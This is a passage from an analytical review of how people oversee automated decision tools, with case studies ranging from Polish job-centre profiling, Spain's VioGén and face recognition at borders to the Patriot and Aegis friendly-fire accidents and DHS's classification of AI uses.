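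The review's strongest case for giving the machine more power comes from a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained an algorithm on bail cases and estimated that letting it choose whom to release could cut crime, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Judges in their data released some of the riskiest defendants when the current charge was minor. The algorithm was more sophisticated than the PSA, which could explain why it appeared to beat judges while the PSA did not. But it was never used to decide a real case, and the simulation had to estimate how jailed people would have behaved if released.

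The conclusion that judges do not rely too much on computers is based on studies of a few tools, nearly all American and most of them simple checklists. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose the studies through targeted searches rather than an exhaustive one, and they call for research that follows judges for longer. Judges might become less vigilant with a tool that was visibly right nearly all the time, as people in laboratory studies did with reliable machines.

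### Job counsellors in Poland

Counsellors in Poland's job centres were allowed to overrule the profiling tool that rationed help with finding work, but they almost never did. The tool sorted jobseekers into three groups using 24 pieces of information, eight from the jobseeker's file and most of the rest from an interview. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that the tool put 2% of jobseekers in the first group, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The second group could apply for the widest range of help, and most people in the third were offered nothing.

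Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite labour ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of unemployed people's profiles. About half the counsellors (49.3%) had changed at least one. Each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, so the rate amounts to one or two changes per counsellor if they profiled everyone once.

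To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification and was shown a warning that the system recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that most counsellors lacked the time to consider the result in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. In December 2014, the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. In 2015, more than two-thirds of interviews took four minutes or less.

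The override rate alone makes this oversight look nominal, because it does not capture everything the counsellors did. They entered the answers that the software used to calculate the profile, and jobseekers could not see the options. One question, about what made it difficult to take a job, had 22 possible answers, none of which mentioned homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, a counsellor might tick "too much competition", ask further questions until a listed problem came up, or make sure that the person ended up in the third group, whatever the automatic score. Counsellors who influenced the result in these ways had no need to override it afterwards.

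Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, call such workarounds invisible discretion. They found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly. HIIG reports that many clerks treated the computer's result as final, while others used it as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted the profile to suit what the jobseeker wanted.

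Discretion that counsellors use without recording it is not necessarily good oversight. Placing a homeless person in the third group cut that person off from most help, and jobseekers had no right to appeal against their profile. Managers who saw only the override log could not distinguish a counsellor who accepted every result from one who had adjusted the answers beforehand, so they could not learn from either.

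Staff rarely overrode the tool, but many job centres were dissatisfied with it. AlgorithmWatch reports that in a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed in the third group. In 2018, the Constitutional Court ruled against it on the narrower ground that parliament, not the government, should have decided which personal data to use. The government abolished the system in 2019.

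### Police risk tools in Spain and Durham

Apart from face recognition, where software suggests a match for an officer to check, police have used automated advice mainly to estimate who is dangerous or in danger. Spain introduced VioGén in 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again after she has reported him. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection the woman receives. The officer can raise the level but not lower it.

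The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the computer's rating in about 95% of cases. Eticas did not have access to the system's internal data, and the figure can't show how many of the unchanged ratings were too low. Because officers could only raise ratings, it also can't show how often they thought a rating was too high.

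The New York Times reported in 2024 that a judicial review had examined the killings of 98 women assessed by Spain's VioGén system, which had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. These deaths show that a low rating could be disastrously wrong, but not that officers working alone would have done better. If most women receive the lowest ratings, many of the killings may fall in that group even when the software ranks risks fairly well. To judge the officers' contribution, Spain would need to know how they would have rated the same women before seeing the software's rating. A revised system, VioGén 2, replaced the original in 2025.

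Durham Constabulary in north-east England used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to advise custody officers. It rated arrested people's risk of reoffending within two years as low, moderate or high, and those rated moderate could be considered for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes explain in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018) that the designers deliberately made the model more likely to overestimate risk than to underestimate it. An officer who accepted every forecast would therefore have accepted many overestimates, and some people would have lost the chance to avoid prosecution. Tests of HART's accuracy can't show how often officers accepted its overestimates. Durham has since stopped using the tool.

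### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how staff responded to incorrect scores. Screeners there answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. Since 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 based on the family's records. For a time, the fault caused the tool to miscalculate some inputs, so some of the scores screeners saw were too high or too low.

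De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners took the tool into account but were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could draw on what the caller had told them and on the family's records, which seems to have helped them recognise wrong scores.

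The study counted a score as wrong if it differed from the one the tool should have produced. Even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger, and the study offers less evidence about whether screeners noticed that kind of error. It is still evidence that people can work with a score every day and keep thinking for themselves. Together with the trial in which child protection workers and an algorithm reduced injuries, it suggests that staff in this field often add something useful. Allegheny kept the tool and later introduced revised versions.

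### Why judges overruled the computer and counsellors did not

*How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the Polish system, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting people work in. It identifies four kinds of influence: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. All four differed between Virginia's courts and Poland's job centres.

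Judges are supposed to reach their own decisions, and in a survey cited by Stevenson and Doleac, 38% of Virginia's judges said they relied primarily on judicial experience. They could ignore a recommendation to divert without giving a reason, because the worksheet added diversion to the range of sentences the state's guidelines allowed and left the ordinary sentence within it. A Polish counsellor who disagreed with the computer had to write a justification that the ministry might inspect. In the terms of the earlier incentive model, the counsellor had no reason to avoid agreeing with the computer, since only disagreeing took extra time and could bring trouble.

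Fear of blame can make officials harsher or more lenient. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low risk score can offer some protection. Virginia also introduced a tool for sex offenders that could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, yet sentences for rape then became about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac's preferred explanation is that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score. Similarly, a Spanish officer who leaves a low VioGén rating in place can point to the computer, while one who raises a rating or changes a profile has to defend a personal judgement.

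Time also matters, since nobody can properly assess a person's employment prospects in five minutes. But bail hearings are often short too, so a lack of time can't be the whole explanation. Making overrides harder doesn't always prevent them. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to depart from some scores, but they still rejected wrong scores more often than correct ones, perhaps because they had good information about the family and a supervisor who would listen.

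Part of the contrast comes from what the records measure. A Virginia judge receives a finished worksheet and can disagree with it only by choosing another sentence, which the state records, whereas a Polish counsellor could act on a disagreement earlier, while entering the answers. The settings also differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference matters. The Polish ministry could have learned more by dropping the written justification requirement in some randomly chosen offices, then comparing them with the rest on how often counsellors changed profiles and whether jobseekers found work.

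### Colonoscopy after routine use of AI

Bainbridge predicted that people who let a machine do their work would lose the skill to do it themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss among experienced doctors. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves.

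Four centres in Poland began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021, but still performed some without it. Researchers compared the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

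If the AI caused the fall, doctors lost some skill or vigilance within months. A hospital that counts on them to take over when the system fails would then have a weaker safeguard than it thinks. The same would apply to a benefits office that expects caseworkers to decide claims by hand when its computers fail.

But the researchers did not assign patients or doctors to the two periods at random. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies, with and without AI, in the three months after AI was introduced, compared with 795 in the three months before. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The patients may also have differed, since doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of them, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. The study involved just 19 doctors, and it can't show whether they lost skill, paid less attention when the AI was off, or would have recovered after a few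 weeks without it. Hospitals could find out by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then having all of them work without it.

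## Evidence from airport, border and face-recognition checks

An airport screener can work for years without seeing a bomb, whereas doctors find an adenoma in about a quarter of colonoscopies. The screener views X-ray images of bags one after another and has seconds to decide whether each bag is harmless. If she flags one, colleagues typically search it by hand and test it for traces of explosive, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains, so they soon discover a false alarm, but she will almost never hear about a weapon she let through.

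### Searching for what is almost never there

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search artificial bags for a target object. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later paper on cancer screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older research on vigilance tested people watching for brief signals, whereas a bag or a mammogram stays on the screen until the searcher moves on.

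Psychologists explain such misses by distinguishing a searcher's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell threats from harmless objects, from her criterion, which is how suspicious something must look before she flags it. They calculate sensitivity as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The sensitivity measure d′ equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where the hit rate is the share of threats a screener flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags she flags, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A screener who flags 90% of threats and 5% of harmless bags has a d′ of about 2.9. If she becomes more reluctant to flag anything, she might flag 70% of threats and 0.8% of harmless bags. Her d′ would still be about 2.9 because she can tell threats from harmless bags as well as before, but she would miss three times as many threats.

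People demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets become rare, according to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. If only one bag in 10,000 contains a bomb, an odd shape is nearly always harmless, so demanding more evidence reduces the total number of errors. This is a bad policy only because a missed bomb does far more harm than a needless search. The review also reports that people look at fewer of the objects in each image, so they miss some targets without ever seeing them.

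Later researchers found that some laboratory misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "no target" key and pressed it too soon. But slips do not explain all the misses, and Wolfe and his colleagues found that newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets.

Wolfe's team tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including having two people search together, forcing people to answer more slowly and mixing in other, more common targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. In that one, the team interrupted the ordinary searches with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. People then found more of the rare targets, but also raised more false alarms.

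### Fictional threats in real bags

Many airports use threat image projection, which also makes threats more common and gives screeners feedback. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe how it works in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* The system selects a stored X-ray image of a threat, such as a gun, and chooses a position and angle for it in the image of a passenger's bag. It then blends the two images, adjusting colour and brightness to suit the objects that overlap. The screener flags or clears the bag and learns whether she caught a fictional threat, and the system adds the result to her hit rate. At many airports, EU rules require a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Airports thus already plant errors for their staff to find, as Yin and colleagues recommend for overseers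 generally.

The hit rate is less useful as an estimate of how many real weapons screeners would find. It was 88% at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. In their study, 51 screeners rated 600 of the images and judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some guns seemed to pass through a shoe or lay at an odd angle, and others were where no terrorist would hide them, such as on top of a purse. The problem affected 65% of the threats placed among loose items in a tray but only 8% of those in a bag. Because unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, the team thinks the hit rate probably overstates the detection of real ones. However, the raters knew that every image contained a fictional threat and could display a red frame around it, so they may have noticed flaws that a busy screener would not.

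The hit rate also leaves out false alarms, so a screener could score 100% by flagging every bag. It is better suited to comparing screeners with each other, since those who do well on fictional threats also do well on a certification test. Baggage screeners have done far worse on other tests, and *Individual differences* cites miss rates as high as 95%.

### Screeners, software and automatic clearance

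Software can now mark possible explosives in cabin bags, and developers have added algorithms for guns and knives. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares human inspectors with such software on 33,819 X-ray images, with a screening expert judging which decisions were right. The rates below are calculated from its counts. The last row shows what would have happened if the software had cleared every bag it classed as harmless and the inspectors had judged only the rest, making the same decisions as before.

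| Arrangement | Prohibited items found | Harmless bags flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors alone | 90.3% | 4.9% |
| Software alone | 96.1% | 19.7% |
| Software clears, inspectors judge the rest | 86.3% | 1.9% |

The software found more prohibited items than the inspectors did, mainly because it flagged bags more readily. The inspectors were better at distinguishing bags with prohibited items from bags without them, with a d′ of 3.0 compared with about 2.6 for the software. The counts leave out items that both the software and the inspectors missed, so all the detection rates are probably somewhat too high.

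Automatic clearance would have spared the inspectors 61% of the images. But they would still have missed the 840 items they missed when working alone, and the software would have cleared another 339 that they had caught. If staff had instead searched every flagged bag by hand without first judging its image, only those 339 items would have got through, assuming the searches found everything, but staff would have searched 13,240 bags instead of 9,011. Whether automation improves security therefore depends on what happens to the bags that the software does not clear.

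Replacing the inspectors' judgement with the software's would require many more extra searches for each additional item found if threats were rare. About a quarter of the images contained a prohibited item. If only one bag in 1,000 did, and the inspectors and software kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, each additional item found would require about 2,500 extra searches. In practice, the inspectors would probably miss a larger share of items as these became rarer, whereas the software applies the same threshold to every bag. That favours the software, but measuring by how much would require a test with realistically rare threats.

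At many airports, a screener sees the software's advice and makes the final decision. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* explains why screeners might stop searching sooner when the software finds nothing, much as the mammogram readers seem to have searched less with their AI tool.

### From a passport photograph to a choice of faces

Suppose a man who already has an Australian passport applies for another under a false name. Software compares his new photograph with the existing passport photographs and scores each one for similarity. A passport officer then sees his photograph alongside the highest-scoring ones and must decide whether any shows the same man. If she suspects that one does, a specialist facial examiner can investigate.

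In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this last step with real passport photographs and lists of eight candidates. In a separate benchmark, the software had placed the right person among its top eight about 90% of the time. The officers, who checked around 60 such lists a day at work, gave the correct answer for 48.1% of lists. Untrained students and members of the public scored 47.6%, and seven specialist examiners scored 69.1%. Years of service made no difference, but individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so selecting staff by testing them might improve accuracy more than experience does.

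Half the lists did not contain the applicant, so someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the officers, without catching any fraud. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one in 400 real passport applications is fraudulent. At that rate, answering "not there" every time would be right more than 99% of the time. An agency therefore has to measure missed frauds and false accusations separately.

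The search makes the officer's task harder because the software picks the most similar faces from a database of more than a million, so the innocent candidates look like the applicant. The adult photographs were also almost ten years apart on average, and officers had only 18 seconds per list. But officers also struggle with simpler comparisons. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), they compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

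### When the software's answer is on the screen

Passport software leaves the choice to the officer, but other systems display a verdict. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) studied how such a verdict affects people. Volunteers judged 12 pairs of faces. Most saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and each pair's label was reversed for half of these volunteers.

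| Label shown | Different people judged to be the same | Same person recognised |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

A false "same person" label led volunteers to accept about six more impostors in every 100 than they did with no label. Their ability to tell matching faces from non-matching ones hardly changed, which suggests that they still examined the faces but needed less resemblance to call them a match. It made no difference whether they thought the label came from a computer or a person, much as in the experiments with Dutch officials and army cadets. The volunteers had unlimited time, and the effect might be larger at a border, where officers have only seconds.

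People can also trust the software too little. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The participants judged whether the faces matched, saw the answer of a system they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and then answered again. They switched to the system's answer 1,513 times when it was right and 138 times when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have done better by copying the system every time. However, the faces disappeared before the system's answer came up, so participants could not look again, as an officer could.

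In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* (2024), Mueller, Hancock and colleagues made impostors rarer, at 10% of pairs, and used a real system that got every pair right. They told participants that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests, but no participant got every pair right. Participants who saw only "match" or "mismatch" became more inclined to answer "match" than participants in a separate experiment who saw a similarity score, and so missed more impostors. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend showing officers the score, so that they can see when the software is close to its threshold.

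### Opening the gate without an officer

At an airport e-gate, a scanner reads the passport photograph and a camera takes a new picture. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. If the result exceeds a threshold, the gate can open. Human supervisors can override these decisions, according to *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*.

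Automated border gates are a good place to remove the officer from routine clearances. The photographs are usually clear, the software compares only two faces, and an officer can still help a traveller whom the gate refuses. Hua and Mueller's experiments suggest that asking an officer to confirm every match would mostly introduce errors. However, they tested members of the public, and a trained examiner might improve accuracy.

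A border agency that takes this step needs to know how many impostors the gates admit. Because few impostors will come forward, it could send testers through with other people's passports and have examiners review a random sample of accepted travellers. It should also compare false refusals across age and ethnic groups, and it needs to test the officers who handle refusals. Howard and colleagues warn that, because most non-matches have an innocent explanation, officers may get into the habit of explaining them away. An officer could then approve an impostor whom the gate had correctly stopped.

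### Wrongful arrests

An error in a police face-recognition search can put an innocent person in a cell, a more serious harm than the delay a traveller may face after an error at an e-gate. Police often start with a blurry surveillance image, and the culprit may not be in the database, in which case every candidate the search returns is innocent.

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, gave 149 people two simulated face-recognition searches. In one, the three candidates had randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the culprit, but they were no more likely to choose him. The greater problem was that 110 of them chose somebody, although all three candidates were innocent. In the other search, participants most often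 chose whichever man supposedly had a record of similar crimes.

In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after face recognition software wrongly linked him to a theft. *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification* cites his case alongside US government tests in which algorithms produced more false matches for people of colour than for white people, though the better algorithms have since become more accurate. His case shows that human involvement is not a sufficient safeguard, although one case cannot show how often such arrests happen. Asking a witness to confirm the match is a weak second check, because the software picks suspects who look like the culprit.

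Some systems avoid declaring a match. The one used by Italian police always returns 50 ranked candidates (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026, *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*). In an experiment with untrained people, hiding the similarity percentages made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants were right only 67% of the time even with the most successful screen layout.

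### Homeland Security's argument from human review

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) cites the role of its officers when deciding which AI tools need extra safeguards. Under 2025 rules from the White House budget office, AI is "high-impact" if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must test such tools before use, assess and monitor their effects, train staff and give people a way to appeal. The rules presume that law-enforcement and biometric tools are high-impact, but an agency may decide that a particular tool is not.

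FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that DHS listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact in January 2026 and exempted another 46 that the rules presumed to be high-impact. DHS said most of the 46 only supported a decision. One of them, ELITE, helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants, and DHS says its output is limited to addresses in a standard format. Another runs surveillance towers that alert border agents to people, vehicles and animals, and DHS says the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item".

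This argument has some merit, because an alert from a tower does not identify a person or establish whether she may be in the country. Agents have to find that out themselves. If any influence on an officer made a tool high-impact, even a simple motion sensor would qualify, and DHS would have less time to examine the tools that identify people.

Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, replies that nobody can review an AI's output without being influenced by it. The experiment by Howard and colleagues supports her, but it shows that the influence can be modest, and a modest influence need not be a principal basis. Her argument about selection is more persuasive. Agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go, and nobody reviews what a tower fails to flag. An alert may therefore be a principal basis for sending agents to a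 place but not for the arrest they make there. Just Security, writing about an earlier inventory, argues that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor, not the main reason. On that reading, the towers would probably qualify.

DHS has classified its Mobile Fortify app as high-impact, so Froude goes too far when she writes that the department has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools that way. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts 35 high-impact law-enforcement uses. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search for their faces in government databases. These databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

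But the label did not guarantee safeguards. ICE began using the app in May 2025, and by January 2026 it had not finished assessing the app's impact or set up a way to appeal. MeriTalk quotes DHS as saying that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the underlying models. In EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT Nov2025* (2025), privacy and civil liberties campaigners accuse ICE of treating a match as definitive proof of immigration status, although the most recent DHS policy they knew of forbids using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* presents the app as a faster way to confirm identities when agents have limited information, which is also when they have the least evidence for challenging a wrong match.

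DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, three months after the deadline for putting the safeguards in place. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that DHS had filled in most of the missing information about high-impact tools and moved one airport security tool into that class. DHS had also moved a mobile identity tool for travellers out of the class without giving a reason, and deleted what it had published about managing that tool's risks. Tools outside the class do not have to meet the same standards for testing and monitoring. DHS can therefore exempt a tool on the grounds that an officer reviews its output, without measuring how many of the tool's errors the officer catches.

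## Investigations of military failures

The US Army also relied on human review when it took its Patriot air-defence batteries to Iraq in 2003. A Patriot battery tracks objects in the sky by radar, its computer classifies them, and soldiers at the controls can stop it from firing. In the first weeks of the invasion, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Because people had died, investigators worked out what the computer had displayed and how the crews had responded, details that an agency's log of overrides rarely includes.

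### Patriot in Iraq

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet flew towards a Patriot battery, and the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew therefore believed they were under attack. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that they received no "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, the coded reply that a friendly aircraft's transponder sends to a radio query, because either the transponder or the battery's receiver had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery, and they had no wider picture of who was flying where.

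The Royal Air Force's inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Later in the campaign, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after its computer classified the jet as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. Brookings quotes a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, a research institute, which found that the operator agreed "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

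Both crews acted on a wrong output, but the operator in the F/A-18 case had evidence available that he did not check, which is the weak form of automation bias. The crew in the Tornado case had no IFF reply, no view of the surrounding traffic and very little time. Much of the fault in that case lies with whoever sent the crew into action without their equipment.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University report, traces the crews' trust in the computer to the Army. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, meaning that the system fires unless someone stops it. Critics complained that training consisted of rote drills. Patriot also had a reputation for success in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave the crews a reason to trust it, much as the West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as well tested. In some of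 the 2003 accidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a soldier confirmed the shot at a wrongly identified aircraft, so having a human in the loop did not prevent the error.

### Nine missile attacks and 41,000 flights

The Army had expected Iraq to launch many missiles, and a crew that hesitates over each one may respond too late. Instead, American and allied aircraft soon controlled the sky. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft flights in the first 30 days of combat.

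With so few missiles about, even a tiny error rate would make the computer's warnings unreliable. Suppose that each attack consisted of one missile, that the radar saw every flight once, and that the computer recognised every missile but also classified a share q of the aircraft as missiles. The chance that an object labelled as a missile really was one is then

9 / (9 + 41,000 × q)

If the computer mislabels 0.1% of friendly flights as missiles, it labels 41 aircraft as missiles along with the nine real ones, and only 18% of its missile labels are right. Once the error rate exceeds about 0.022%, or one flight in 4,600, more than half the labels are wrong. The two aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down were one in every 20,500 flights, so a computer that was right about 99.995% of friendly flights could still have caused both accidents. The real rates are unknown, since many flights never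 came near a Patriot and others may have passed several.

The same computer would have been much more trustworthy in the war the Army had prepared for. With 900 missiles and 4,100 flights, a q of 0.1% would produce about four false labels, and more than 99% of all labels would be right. The crews had learned habits that suited that war. When the missiles did not come, the computer was as accurate as before, but each warning was far more likely to be false, and the crews were in no position to question it.

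Airport screeners and Patriot crews both look for rare threats, but a screener's false alarm usually leads to a search, while a Patriot crew's can kill a pilot. If 18% of missile labels are right, a crew that fires at all of them destroys between four and five friendly aircraft for every missile it stops. Even that might save lives if each missile would otherwise hit a crowded barracks. But a crew can do better than firing at everything or nothing if it can ask headquarters whether a friendly aircraft is due on that path. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little ability to do this.

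### A crew that can only agree

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the Army study the accidents, argued in 2017 that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that supposedly does the job better than they can. Bainbridge had made a similar argument about chemical plants.

Alertness alone would not have solved the problem, because to catch a Patriot's mistake an operator has to know how the computer classifies objects and in what conditions it tends to get them wrong. Drills in reacting quickly to a display do not teach that. Kahn and colleagues quote the conclusion that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

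If so, a button for confirming each shot may give an army the same false reassurance that can lead a benefits agency to delay testing its software. The RAF's inquiry found that the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad for the weapons Iraq was known to have. Better testing might have revealed this problem.

But training could not have repaired the IFF equipment or delivered the missing radios. The Defense Science Board described the accidents as a series of human and mechanical failures that happened to coincide. Brookings suggests that automation and its speed were probably enough by themselves to cause the Tornado's loss, but it also names two other safeguards that might have prevented it, which fits the Board's description better.

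The Army has since changed its rules so that crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where a person decides whether and when to fire. Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and they typically choose automatic. The new rules protect an aircraft that the computer classifies as an aircraft. But in 2003 the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so a crew following the new rules could still have left both to automatic mode.

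### USS Vincennes

Fifteen years earlier, an American crew had made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can guide the ship's own missiles to them. According to Kahn and colleagues, later analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but crew members reported a descending military one. The captain had less than four minutes to act after first hearing of a possible threat. He ordered his crew to fire, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

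The crew had reason to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The Navy's investigators said the crew had engaged in "scenario fulfillment", meaning that they fitted the data to the attack they expected.

The crew misread the correct altitude or never took it in. They do not seem to have weighed it and rejected it, so the case does not look like algorithm aversion, although Kahn and colleagues present it as a bias against automation. The display probably contributed, because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the crew had to compare successive altitude readings under fire. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested adding that information, which would have been more useful than telling sailors to trust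 Aegis more.

The accident shows that people can introduce a fatal error into correct data. An investigator who looked only at the Patriot accidents might miss this and conclude that more human judgement is always safer. But the accident does not prove that Aegis should have decided by itself. In its most automatic mode, Aegis fires at anything that meets criteria the crew have set in advance, and an unidentified aircraft approaching a warship during a battle might have met them.

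### The Army and the Navy

Patriot and Aegis can do nearly the same things. Crews can identify each aircraft themselves, let the computer identify it, have the computer recommend targets for them to engage, or let the computer fire unless they intervene. Kahn and colleagues compare how the US Army, which operates Patriot, and the US Navy, which operates Aegis, use these options.

| | Army, with Patriot | Navy, with Aegis |
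|---|---|---|
| Identifying aircraft | Crews tended to accept the computer's classification | Several qualified sailors take part, and can identify aircraft manually even in an autonomous mode |
| Guidance | Automatic engagement by default (2002) | Responsibility rests on the sailors on watch (1991) |
| Training | Rote drills | Sailors learn that IFF equipment may malfunction |
| Fatal error | Crews accepted wrong classifications | Crew misread correct data |

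The comparison is good evidence that how much people rely on a machine depends partly on the organisation using it. An organisation can make its staff trusting or sceptical through the default mode it sets, the number of people it assigns and what it rewards in training.

It is weaker evidence about which approach is safer. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes accident, so it may reflect lessons from the accident rather than the habits of the crew that caused it. Its advice is not especially cautious either. If an aircraft does not give the right IFF response and time is short, sailors "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Navy crew following that instruction might have shot down the Tornado too. Both services have used their systems successfully for decades, and a handful of accidents in different wars are not enough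 to show which has the lower error rate.

### A school in the target database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 victims by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. The Minab county prosecutor announced a final figure of 156 in April, down from an earlier Iranian count of 168. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths in March, and Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) gives at least 175. A CNN report carried by the television station KEYT gives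 the highest count, citing Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* cites state media for 168 deaths in all, so CNN may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, but within two weeks a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, according to an official quoted by Michigan Public. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 11 March with the same finding and the apparent cause, outdated targeting data. The US government has still not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (CENTCOM), has testified only that the strike "correlated" with an American attack.

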